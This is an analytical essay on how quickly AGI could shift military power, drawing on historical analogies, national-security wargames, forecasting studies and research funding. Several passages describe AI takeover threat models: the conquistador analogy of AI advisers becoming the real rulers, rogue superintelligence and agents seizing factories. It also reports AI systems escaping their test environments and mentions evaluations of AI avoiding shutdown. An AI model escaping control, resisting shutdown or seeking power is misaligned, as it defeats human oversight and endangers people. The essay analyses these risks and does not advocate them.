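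The choice of starting point matters just as much for AI. Ding and Dafoe start from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, add the four decades that electricity took, and suggest that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Someone could instead count from the arrival of AGI. The median date for that in the survey of national security practitioners is 2032, and adding the 14 years that naval radio took would give 2046. Ding and Dafoe also mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

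Their comparison of Britain and Russia is more persuasive. The Russian military worked hard to adopt electricity and was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people, and it imported critical parts. When war cut off the imports in 1914, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg that year, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans listened to Russian marching orders, won the battle and captured 100,000 men. Yet Russia's submarines were close to Britain's in quality, so general backwardness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

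Electricity is a weaker precedent for the gradual view than it first appears, because a general-purpose technology may spread slowly and still leave one army disastrously behind another. Horowitz, who calls AI an "enabler", suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might spread quickly to many countries and narrow the gaps between them. But Ding and Dafoe expect the countries with the broadest base of AI engineers to keep their lead. Horowitz later told ChinaTalk that it wasn't clear whether gains in national security would be proportional to advances in AI. If they weren't, a small lead in AI could bring a large gain in security or almost none.

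Those who expect faster change usually reply that electricity did not design its own uses, so people had to invent the motors, redesign the factories and train the electricians. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related objection, predicting that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting systems will make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Ding and Dafoe concede part of this by listing autonomy among the ways AI differs from electricity.

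How much time this would save depends on what caused the original delay. Inventing complementary machines and training experts caused much of it, and a very capable AI could do the inventing and replace many of the experts. Rebuilding factories and overcoming resistance from naval officers also took time. The resistance ended only after a world war, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson. If invention and training accounted for half of a 40-year delay, about 20 years would remain unless AI also sped up construction and politics.

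### The conquistadors

In one sentence, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors, without discussing the history. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had made the argument at length in the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Kokotajlo wanted to refute the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

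Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and took him hostage. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

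Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa, while the Aztecs had never met anyone like Cortés.

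Historians put much more weight on local allies. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his army, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. A commenter on one of Kokotajlo's talks cites *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to point out that Mexico's peoples were often hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest local power. They saw themselves as using the Spanish to defeat the Aztecs.

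Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war that followed gave him a chance to conquer the empire. Many historians think European germs did more to destroy these empires than European weapons or cunning.

Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Smallpox also reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. The numbers partly support Kokotajlo. If Cortés began with one soldier for every 10,000 people in the empire, and disease killed nine in ten of those people, he would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. But an empire that loses most of its people, including its rulers, may no longer be able to give orders or feed an army.

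Kokotajlo has made the conquistadors' local allies part of his argument. In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory attracts more supporters for the next battle. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers. This answers the historians fairly well, but it makes the comparison support the idea that an AI could gain power by exploiting human divisions. Hendrycks and colleagues use the comparison to show a superior technology overwhelming a united opponent, which it doesn't support. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, inflicting heavy losses, and he needed a coalition to return.

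Kokotajlo's choice of cases is a weakness. He says that he is not a historian and that he wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles, though he later read several books and kept his conclusion. He predicted that there would be a third conqueror like the other two, went looking for one, and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of until that morning. This was a small success for the theory, but Kokotajlo was searching for conquests that worked. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas and mostly starved. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa for another three and a half centuries, largely because malaria and other diseases killed them.

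Even the successful conquests took longer than they seem to have. Spain did not fully control Peru until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived, and Inca rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements in the meantime. The Spanish saved time by leaving local rulers in place and collecting tribute through existing systems. A country or an AI that took over a modern state the same way would need far fewer soldiers and administrators, but it would depend on the cooperation of people who might change sides.

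### What the comparisons can establish

The table puts the three cases side by side.

| | Atomic bomb | Electricity | Conquistadors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event or many | One test, then years of production | Many inventions over decades | A few dramatic captures within long wars |
| Size of the gap | Total for four years, but with few bombs | Modest in each use, large in combination | Better weapons and ships, far fewer soldiers |
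| Physical production | Reactors and uranium plants | Power stations, wiring, rebuilt factories | Little, because allies supplied most of the army |
| Could the weaker side copy or adapt? | Yes, in four years | Only with its own electrical industry | Partly, but usually too late |

AI doesn't exactly match any of the three cases. A hacking model is most like the conquistadors in how little its owner has to build, while a fleet of robotic aircraft is more like the bomb. Rivals may copy AI advances faster than in any of the three cases. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, inferred from the Chinese company DeepSeek that a rival could follow an AI breakthrough in about three months, compared with three years for the hydrogen bomb. During an intelligence explosion, though, even three months could be a large lead.

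People have to decide how AI will behave before they can choose a comparison. Those who expect an intelligence explosion will find electricity irrelevant because it couldn't improve itself, while those who doubt the explosion will find the bomb irrelevant because they don't expect AI to reach a threshold. History also contains so many technologies and wars that each side could be sure of finding a case it liked, so such a case should hardly change anyone's estimate of how fast AI will alter military power.

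The comparisons are more useful for rebutting sweeping claims. The conquistadors show that a conqueror does not have to start out stronger than everyone else combined, and the atomic bomb shows that a monopoly on a terrifying weapon does not automatically bring obedience. The comparisons can also help with narrower questions, such as how long a navy takes to accept a technology that weakens its captains' authority.

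The comparisons also show how unreliable forecasts can be. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* treats the American monopoly on the atomic bomb as a lesson in predicting technology. Gordin found that contemporary guesses about how long it would last ranged from two years to forever. Groves, an engineer who knew how hard the factories had been to build, estimated 20 years. One of his main reasons was his uranium purchases, which he could not discuss because they were classified. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues tended to say about five years, which was nearly right.

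The people closest to a technology do not always predict its military uses so well. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Other enthusiasts expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, still worried about a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into one. He thought it unlikely and suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft instead, which became radar.

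Gordin also noticed that the people who asked how long the Soviet Union would need rarely said whether they meant a test, a bomb that an aircraft could carry, or a stockpile. The Soviet Union had only one bomb in August 1949 and used it in the test. Someone who had predicted the date of the test exactly would still have known very little about when the Soviet Union could fight a nuclear war.

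## Exercises and workshops on the arrival of AGI

Because history can't show what a government would do in the first days after a company claimed to have built AGI, researchers have asked officials and experts to act out such a crisis or plan for it together. The results are good evidence of how beliefs about AI affect decisions, but poor evidence of how fast AI will change war, because the designers choose the pace in advance.

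### Two Moonshots

RAND's Day After AGI exercises take two hours and have 10 to 16 players, who usually act as the president's senior national security officials. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players face a crisis in two turns and recommend a response after each. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs in about a year, covering nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. The method has since spread to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

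RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players had to judge whether either claim was believable. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended more investment, looser energy regulations, and access to sensitive or even classified government data.

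Players disagreed most about what it would mean for China to reach AGI first. Predd and colleagues found that those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

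So a belief about AGI could push a government into hasty action even if it was false. Mueller has the same concern about Chinese leaders. But the exercise doesn't prove that the belief caused the advice, because someone who already wanted to confront China might cite a first-mover advantage to justify it.

RAND could test this by telling three of six groups, chosen at random, that AGI would bring a lasting lead, and telling the other three that rivals would soon catch up. If the briefing made no difference and three groups were going to be aggressive anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three told of a lasting lead is 1 in 20. With ten groups split five and five, the equivalent chance is 1 in 252. Ten runs are feasible, since RAND ran its Viral Uplift exercises, about an AI-designed virus, ten times with 119 participants.

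Players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gives a durable first-mover advantage. This is the question defense analysts and AI-risk researchers disagree on, and running more exercises cannot answer it.

### Robot Insurgency and the designers' choice of pace

In Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times in 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players thought that if China was responsible, the attack would be an act of war and the United States might have to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks, which the United States could hardly seek while also moving against China.

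Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The results therefore partly reflect what AI policy researchers think officials should do.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the exercises take place 12 to 18 months in the future, and that players must assume technology and world politics have otherwise changed little. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, a week after the attack, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and have started taking over factories. The script sets this pace, and the setup also gives armed forces no time to adapt, which is one of the conditions under which the abrupt view is most plausible. These choices are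 reasonable in an exercise meant to prepare officials for a crisis, and Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

### Games run by AI-risk researchers

People who worry about advanced AI have developed games of their own. In Intelligence Rising, four teams typically play technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. They compete for researchers, chips and data while AI grows more powerful. The game's facilitators have published observations from 43 games over four years.

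Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) summarizes the main patterns. The companies usually race each other, and they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The facilitators also found that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI down without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

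The race is weak evidence because the game puts players in conditions that resemble a race, and its developers want to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The use of force is more interesting, since a losing team could choose to catch up instead. It counts somewhat against Horowitz's expectation that a government with doubts would rather wait than attack a nuclear-armed country. But real leaders would have much more reason to hesitate than a player, who risks only losing a game.

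An additional problem with games based on *AI 2027* is that the scenario already reflects earlier games, since the AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it. If players who start from the scenario's assumptions reach a similar ending, their result provides little independent support for it.

### Workshops in Washington and Ottawa

On September 18, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a meeting on AGI in the US Capitol. About 80 people attended from government, national security institutions, universities and companies, including two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes the meeting. Participants discussed how to define AGI, what warning signs might precede it, and which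 "no-regrets" steps the government could take, meaning steps that would be useful whichever forecast was right.

Participants disagreed about what AGI is and when it might arrive. One speaker thought of it as mental labor limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that keeps armies in a permanent fog of war, and another as a system that automates AI research. These definitions suggest different speeds of change. The view that change will be abrupt rests on automated AI research, while a deception machine might slow a war down by helping forces hide. Estimates of AGI's arrival ranged from this decade to 10 or 20 years away, and some participants doubted that the concept was coherent.

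Several speakers came close to the gradual view when discussing China. They thought the Chinese government cared more about spreading AI through existing industries than about reaching AGI, and that using good models widely might matter more to success than having the best one. Others warned that early adopters could accumulate advantages in research and military operations.

Participants did agree that the government should make contingency plans, run more wargames and learn to test advanced AI for itself. Both groups can easily support these steps without giving up anything they believe. Two Moonshots presents a harder choice, between racing China and seeking an agreement with it, and no answer to it fits what both groups believe.

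The Canadian workshop took place in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. The table is based on the account in *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota.

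| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as now, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defenses |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
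| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the five scenarios to expose neglected risks, and they asked people to set aside which was most likely. Three of the five involve superintelligence, but that proportion is not an estimate of its probability. The two authors consider a stall in AI progress unlikely, and they think AGI or superintelligence could arrive within five years, possibly in as little as one or two.

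The scenarios vary how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier, but not how quickly armed forces could turn AI into usable military power. As a result, no scenario is devoted to a world with a controllable superintelligence in 2030 and armies that take another decade to absorb it, which is close to what Fearon and Weisiger would expect if superintelligence came that early. Leaving this case out of a workshop may lead officials to assume that early superintelligence would bring sudden military dominance.

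### Brundage and Kreps on speed

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when no government knows how far its rivals have got. States that can't tell whether a rival's new technology is for attack or defense tend to assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Governments can't count AI systems by satellite as they can missiles, so the uncertainty could be worse this time. Kreps would shorten this period by moving quickly and fairly openly. Once AGI exists, she thinks, it could help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a threat.

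Miles Brundage thinks fast competition makes companies and governments careless. By 2025, leading AI companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes delayed releasing models for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also fears a preemptive war against a country about to pull ahead, and a "flash war" in which automated weapons respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, but with AI the situation could change within weeks.

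A simple calculation shows when Kreps would be right. If a slow path to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 2% risk of a major war each year, the total risk is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If racing cuts the period to three years, the total risk is lower as long as the yearly risk stays below about 12.6%, roughly six times the yearly risk on the slow path.

But this calculation assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives. Brundage expects fierce competition to continue, and if the first AGI gave its owner a growing lead, the most dangerous years might only be starting. Kreps's window of 15 to 30 years also leaves a much longer period of uncertainty to shorten than Brundage's path, which ends in 2027. Progress in 2026 has been closer to his expectations than to hers.

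Kreps and Brundage agree that openness would help. Kreps assumes rivals will be able to see published test results and roughly how much computing power each side uses, though she concedes that a country seeking a temporary edge may hide its progress. Brundage wants outside inspectors to verify compliance with safety standards. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic published detailed results for Mythos Preview, which gave other governments a good idea of what the model could do. But they learned much less about whatever the company had not yet announced, which would most worry a government afraid of a sudden lead.

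### Asking both groups the same questions

A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, provides a better model for studying the dispute. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

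Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap, so most of their disagreement must have been about things that evidence before 2030 can't settle. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, with median estimates of 30% and 40%.

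The institute's later work includes its panel of AI experts and its advice on the IST survey. The AI systems that escaped their test environments in 2026 did part of what the 2024 question describes, though escaping a test environment is easier than surviving outside one.

Nobody has yet run a comparable study on military power, but the method may suit that subject better. The dispute is about what happens within a few years of AGI, not by 2100, and many of the steps involved leave visible traces. The organizers would recruit equal numbers from both groups, give everyone the same definitions, and ask conditional questions such as these:

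- If AGI arrives in 2029 and the nearest rival is a year behind, how likely is it that the leader could impose its will on every rival within three years?
- How would the answer change if the rival were only three months behind?
- How would it change if the leader had to rely on the factories that existed in 2029?

People whose answers differed widely only on the last question would know they disagreed mainly about production. The organizers could also build the same conditions into a RAND exercise and vary the pace between groups.

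Each person would then name evidence that would change their estimate. In the earlier example, a skeptic gives the leader a 2% chance of a decisive advantage after AGI, and a believer gives it 50%. They might consider whether, before 2030, any army will take a new AI-designed weapon from first design to large-scale use within six months. These numbers are invented.

| | Estimate now | Chance that it happens | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
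|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 2% | 10% | 11% | 1% |
| Believer | 50% | 70% | 53% | 43% |

Each person's possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. For the believer, 0.7 × 53% + 0.3 × 43% = 50%. Someone who says the weapon would raise their estimate but its absence wouldn't change it is contradicting themselves. In this example the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 42 whatever happens, because the person whose prediction fails moves toward the other's estimate. Writing the numbers down beforehand also makes it harder for either person to explain away the result.

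The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, recommends that policymakers ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course. Timing is a particular problem for those who expect abrupt change, because if an intelligence explosion lasts only a few months, the strongest evidence for it might appear when rivals could no longer respond. They would therefore have to name earlier signs that they expect and skeptics don't, such as present-day AI quickly reducing the time needed to test and produce ordinary weapons.

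## How methods, careers and funding shape the estimates

The two groups would probably pick different early signs. Most defense analysts start from past wars, the habits of large organizations and a long record of weapons that performed worse than promised, while most AI-risk researchers start from trends in AI ability, models of growth and worst-case scenarios. These starting points partly determine how fast each group expects change to come, and both groups also have to consider their careers and funders.

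### Two starting points

CSET, for example, took the defense approach when it compared AI with past revolutions in military affairs. Those revolutions combined new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and organizations that adapted. By that standard, CSET judged at the time that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs fundamentally.

A laboratory can produce only the first component. The other three depend on people who buy equipment, write doctrine and promote officers, so an analyst who requires all four will forecast slow change almost regardless of what the AI can do. Requiring all four helps guard against fads, but it could lead the analyst to miss a change that doesn't need the other three, such as an AI that acts without an army.

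Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show the other approach. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had tried to guess a plausible continuation for each year, without being confident of every detail. *AI 2027* has much the same structure. Each period in such a story begins with the AI of the previous one, so every gain helps to produce the next. Delays in factories and armies appear only where the writers add them, and the writers know less about armies than about AI.

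Collier calls the 2021 predictions "frighteningly accurate". That is good evidence that Kokotajlo can forecast AI, even considering that people mostly reread old forecasts that came true. It provides little evidence about his forecasts of military power, because those have hardly been tested.

AI-risk researchers also point to how often forecasters have moved their dates. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about human extinction, reports that forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have probably been reacting too slowly.

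According to the same page, not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away. This is true, and a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't make an early date likely. A disaster with a 2% chance may deserve a large budget, and people who hear about it every week may start to think of it as probable. Defense analysts can make the opposite mistake and treat 2% as zero.

Both styles appear in both professions. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025), a commentary from the defense think tank CNAS, recommends precautions against the worst outcomes because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, takes slow adoption seriously. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does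 half of them. He sees only a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than three years.

Research on political forecasting should make both groups modest. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored forecasts that 284 experts had made over about two decades. They did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who combined several. Simple extrapolation doesn't settle this dispute, though, because defense analysts extrapolate from how slowly armies have changed and AI-risk researchers from how quickly AI has improved.

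### Charges of hype and complacency

Jon Lindsay, who put the chance of AGI at about zero, accuses its promoters of "securitization", an academic term that here means exaggerating a security threat for gain. He thinks the same happened with cyber conflict, where talk of catastrophic war drew attention away from ordinary espionage.

Lindsay says AI companies, defense contractors and military procurement offices all benefit. AI companies need investors, and he cites forecasts that data center spending will reach $3 trillion by 2029 or more than $5 trillion by 2030. These companies also call for safety rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Defense contractors are building expensive AI weapons, and the procurement offices that buy them can justify the cost by warning that China or Russia might reach superintelligence first.

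Companies do have this conflict of interest. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI was making products for military and intelligence customers while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Two months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", although his company's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone.

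But Lindsay's charge is hard to test, because he says that dreams of paradise and nightmares of apocalypse both help to sell AI, so he could count almost anything a company says about AGI as marketing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also fits his account badly, because a company interested only in military sales would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. And some firms profit from the view that change will be gradual. A company that makes crewed fighter jets, for example, has a financial reason to doubt that they will be obsolete in five years. Lindsay himself says that motivated exaggeration is not the only problem, and his philosophical argument about machines doesn't depend on whether anyone profits from AI.

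Many respondents to the IST survey made the opposite charge, that officials are complacent. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Another said of the national security community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon had received its wake-up call about AI and now needed "to get out of bed".

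This charge is easier to believe than Lindsay's because many of the people making it have worked in the institutions they criticize. It also supports the gradual view, though they may not intend it to. If American officials are as slow as these respondents think, the armed forces will probably be slow to use AGI too. Complacency would then be most dangerous if a rival's government moved faster or if an AI could act without any government's help.

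One respondent thought that the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. Another said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and soon, but underestimate how hard it is to build AI into military equipment. Such errors don't cancel out, since a ministry could trust an unreliable chatbot with intelligence analysis this year and still have no plan for a much better system three years later.

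Both charges may have a common cause. Several respondents said the government lacks the expertise to test AI for itself and depends on what companies tell it. Officials who can't tell a real advance from a sales pitch may trust companies' claims too much or, after a few disappointments, too little.

### Who pays for the research

RAND receives money from the military and from people worried about AI. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. About $185 million, or 39%, came from the Army, the Air Force, the Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies. Contributions and foundations supplied another $91 million, or 19%, but many of those donors care about health, education or other subjects unrelated to AI.

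RAND pays for its AGI work out of operating income and gifts. The donors listed by Kreps and colleagues include Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. Several of these donors have made AI risk a priority. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, but omits Tallinn and uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving.

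Four of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND add up to $24.5 million:

- Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund.
- Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October 2023.
- A later gift from Open Philanthropy provided $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center, which housed the AGI initiative.
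- Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million in May 2025, to be divided among several programs, including a China research center and RAND's graduate school.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decided how to spend the money, and not all of it went to AGI research. The total is small compared with one year of defense revenue, but it could matter a lot in a field with few other funders.

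The Future of Life Institute supported the IST survey as a partner and paid for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in the Capitol. In October 2025, the month IST launched the survey project, the Future of Life Institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the federation says the views in its report are the authors' own.

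RAND likewise states that its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* repeats the statement on its current page. Disclosing donors helps readers know where to look for bias, but neither the disclosure nor a donor's known opinions can prove whether the money had an effect.

Funding probably affects which questions researchers ask more than what they find. A donor who worries about AGI can get more research on it, without changing any findings, by giving to people who already think the subject is important. Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's earlier work had impressed it. The published IST results include several questions on catastrophe and loss of control but none on whether the first country with AGI could dominate its rivals. A defense ministry paying for the same survey might have asked about that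 first.

RAND's publications are some evidence that donors don't dictate results. The AGI initiative published Fearon's case against a sudden wonder weapon. Wang and colleagues used gifts from AI-risk donors to study how China's military writes about AI, and found that more than 100 articles from 2024 and 2025 dealt largely with faster targeting and better logistics. The articles contained little about uncontrolled AI, escalation, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that these omissions could be blind spots. That may be right, but the list closely matches what RAND's AGI researchers already worried about, and a Chinese officer might question the American priorities instead.

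The military funds computer scientists as well as defense analysts. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Defense Department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those aimed at AI researchers. They describe the funding as a form of enlistment. It is hard to tell whether such funding favors predictions of fast or slow change, because the threat of sudden change can justify a bigger budget, while a forecast of slow change protects existing programs.

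### The price of being wrong

An officer who persuades the navy to cancel a ship because AI will soon make it useless gets the blame if AI disappoints, but if the ship is built and AI does make it useless, everyone who approved it shares the blame. IST respondents complained that the government tolerates almost no failed programs, which makes recommending the ship even safer. Ridicule has also discouraged predictions of rapid change. Zweibelson recalls that until recently, strategists could laugh as AI futurists were shown out of the room. An academic who predicts AGI by 2030 can be proved wrong in a few years, while one who predicts gradual change over decades may retire before the prediction can be tested.

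AI-risk researchers face different consequences for being wrong. A false alarm might embarrass them, but they believe a missed danger could kill everyone. Their community can also add social pressure. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Somebody who found a job, friends and a grant through that community might hesitate to conclude that the danger is small.

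These penalties can make people with the same beliefs sound very different. Suppose a person thinks a danger has probability *p*, and that a false alarm would harm them by *F* and a missed danger by *M*. Speaking out is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). The values of *F* and *M* in this table are invented.

| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Speaks out if the danger is more likely than |
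|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| AI-risk researcher | 1 | 99 | 1% |

If a researcher and an officer both privately put the danger at 10%, the researcher will warn the public and the officer will keep quiet. A reader who sees only their public behavior will think they disagree about the danger. Asking each for a probability would show that they agree, provided they answered honestly.

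The pressures don't always work this way. Zweibelson published a very bold forecast with a military press. Skeptics can also build a reputation by attacking a popular idea. An AI-risk researcher whose predicted dates keep passing without incident will eventually lose an audience.

### How to allow for bias

An incentive to make a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons would be no stronger or weaker if a submarine builder had funded it, because readers can check each step themselves. They have to rely much more on the speaker's honesty when a company describes a model that no outsider has tested or an army reports on its own drone strikes.

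For claims like these, a reader can ask how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's unreleased AI can disable an enemy's air defenses. The company would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it weren't. After the announcement, the reader's estimate should rise only to 27%:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

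Suppose a jet manufacturer says that drones will make its own jets obsolete within five years. The reader again starts out thinking the claim is 20% likely. The manufacturer might say this 30% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. The same calculation gives 71%, so statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Alexander's long diffusion gap is a mild example, since it makes the scenario in *AI 2027* look less likely.

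The IST survey and the Federation of American Scientists' meeting both found support for preparing early, but they had the same funder and probably drew on overlapping circles of experts. Treating them as independent could count the same opinions twice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups.

Someone who dismissed every company's claim about AI in 2025 as marketing would have been badly surprised by 2026, so readers should be more willing to believe AI companies about what their models can do. But that record gives readers little reason to trust the companies' predictions about how wars will go.

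### People who changed their minds

Most of the people who have publicly changed their minds have changed their forecast dates. Patel and Cotra revised their forecasts in 2026 because AI had advanced faster than they expected. Some IST respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that they had shortened their own timelines within a few months for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists reported that participants at the Capitol meeting noted that AGI forecasts had a poor record but that experts' dates had kept getting earlier. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their dates both earlier and later.

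Changes of mind about what AGI would do to military power are much harder to find. The War on the Rocks essay on Ukraine revised some of its authors' earlier views, but it was about drones, not AGI. This is unsurprising, because the news that changed people's predicted dates for AGI was mostly about AI itself. News of a new mathematical proof, for example, doesn't show how long a shipyard takes to build a submarine.
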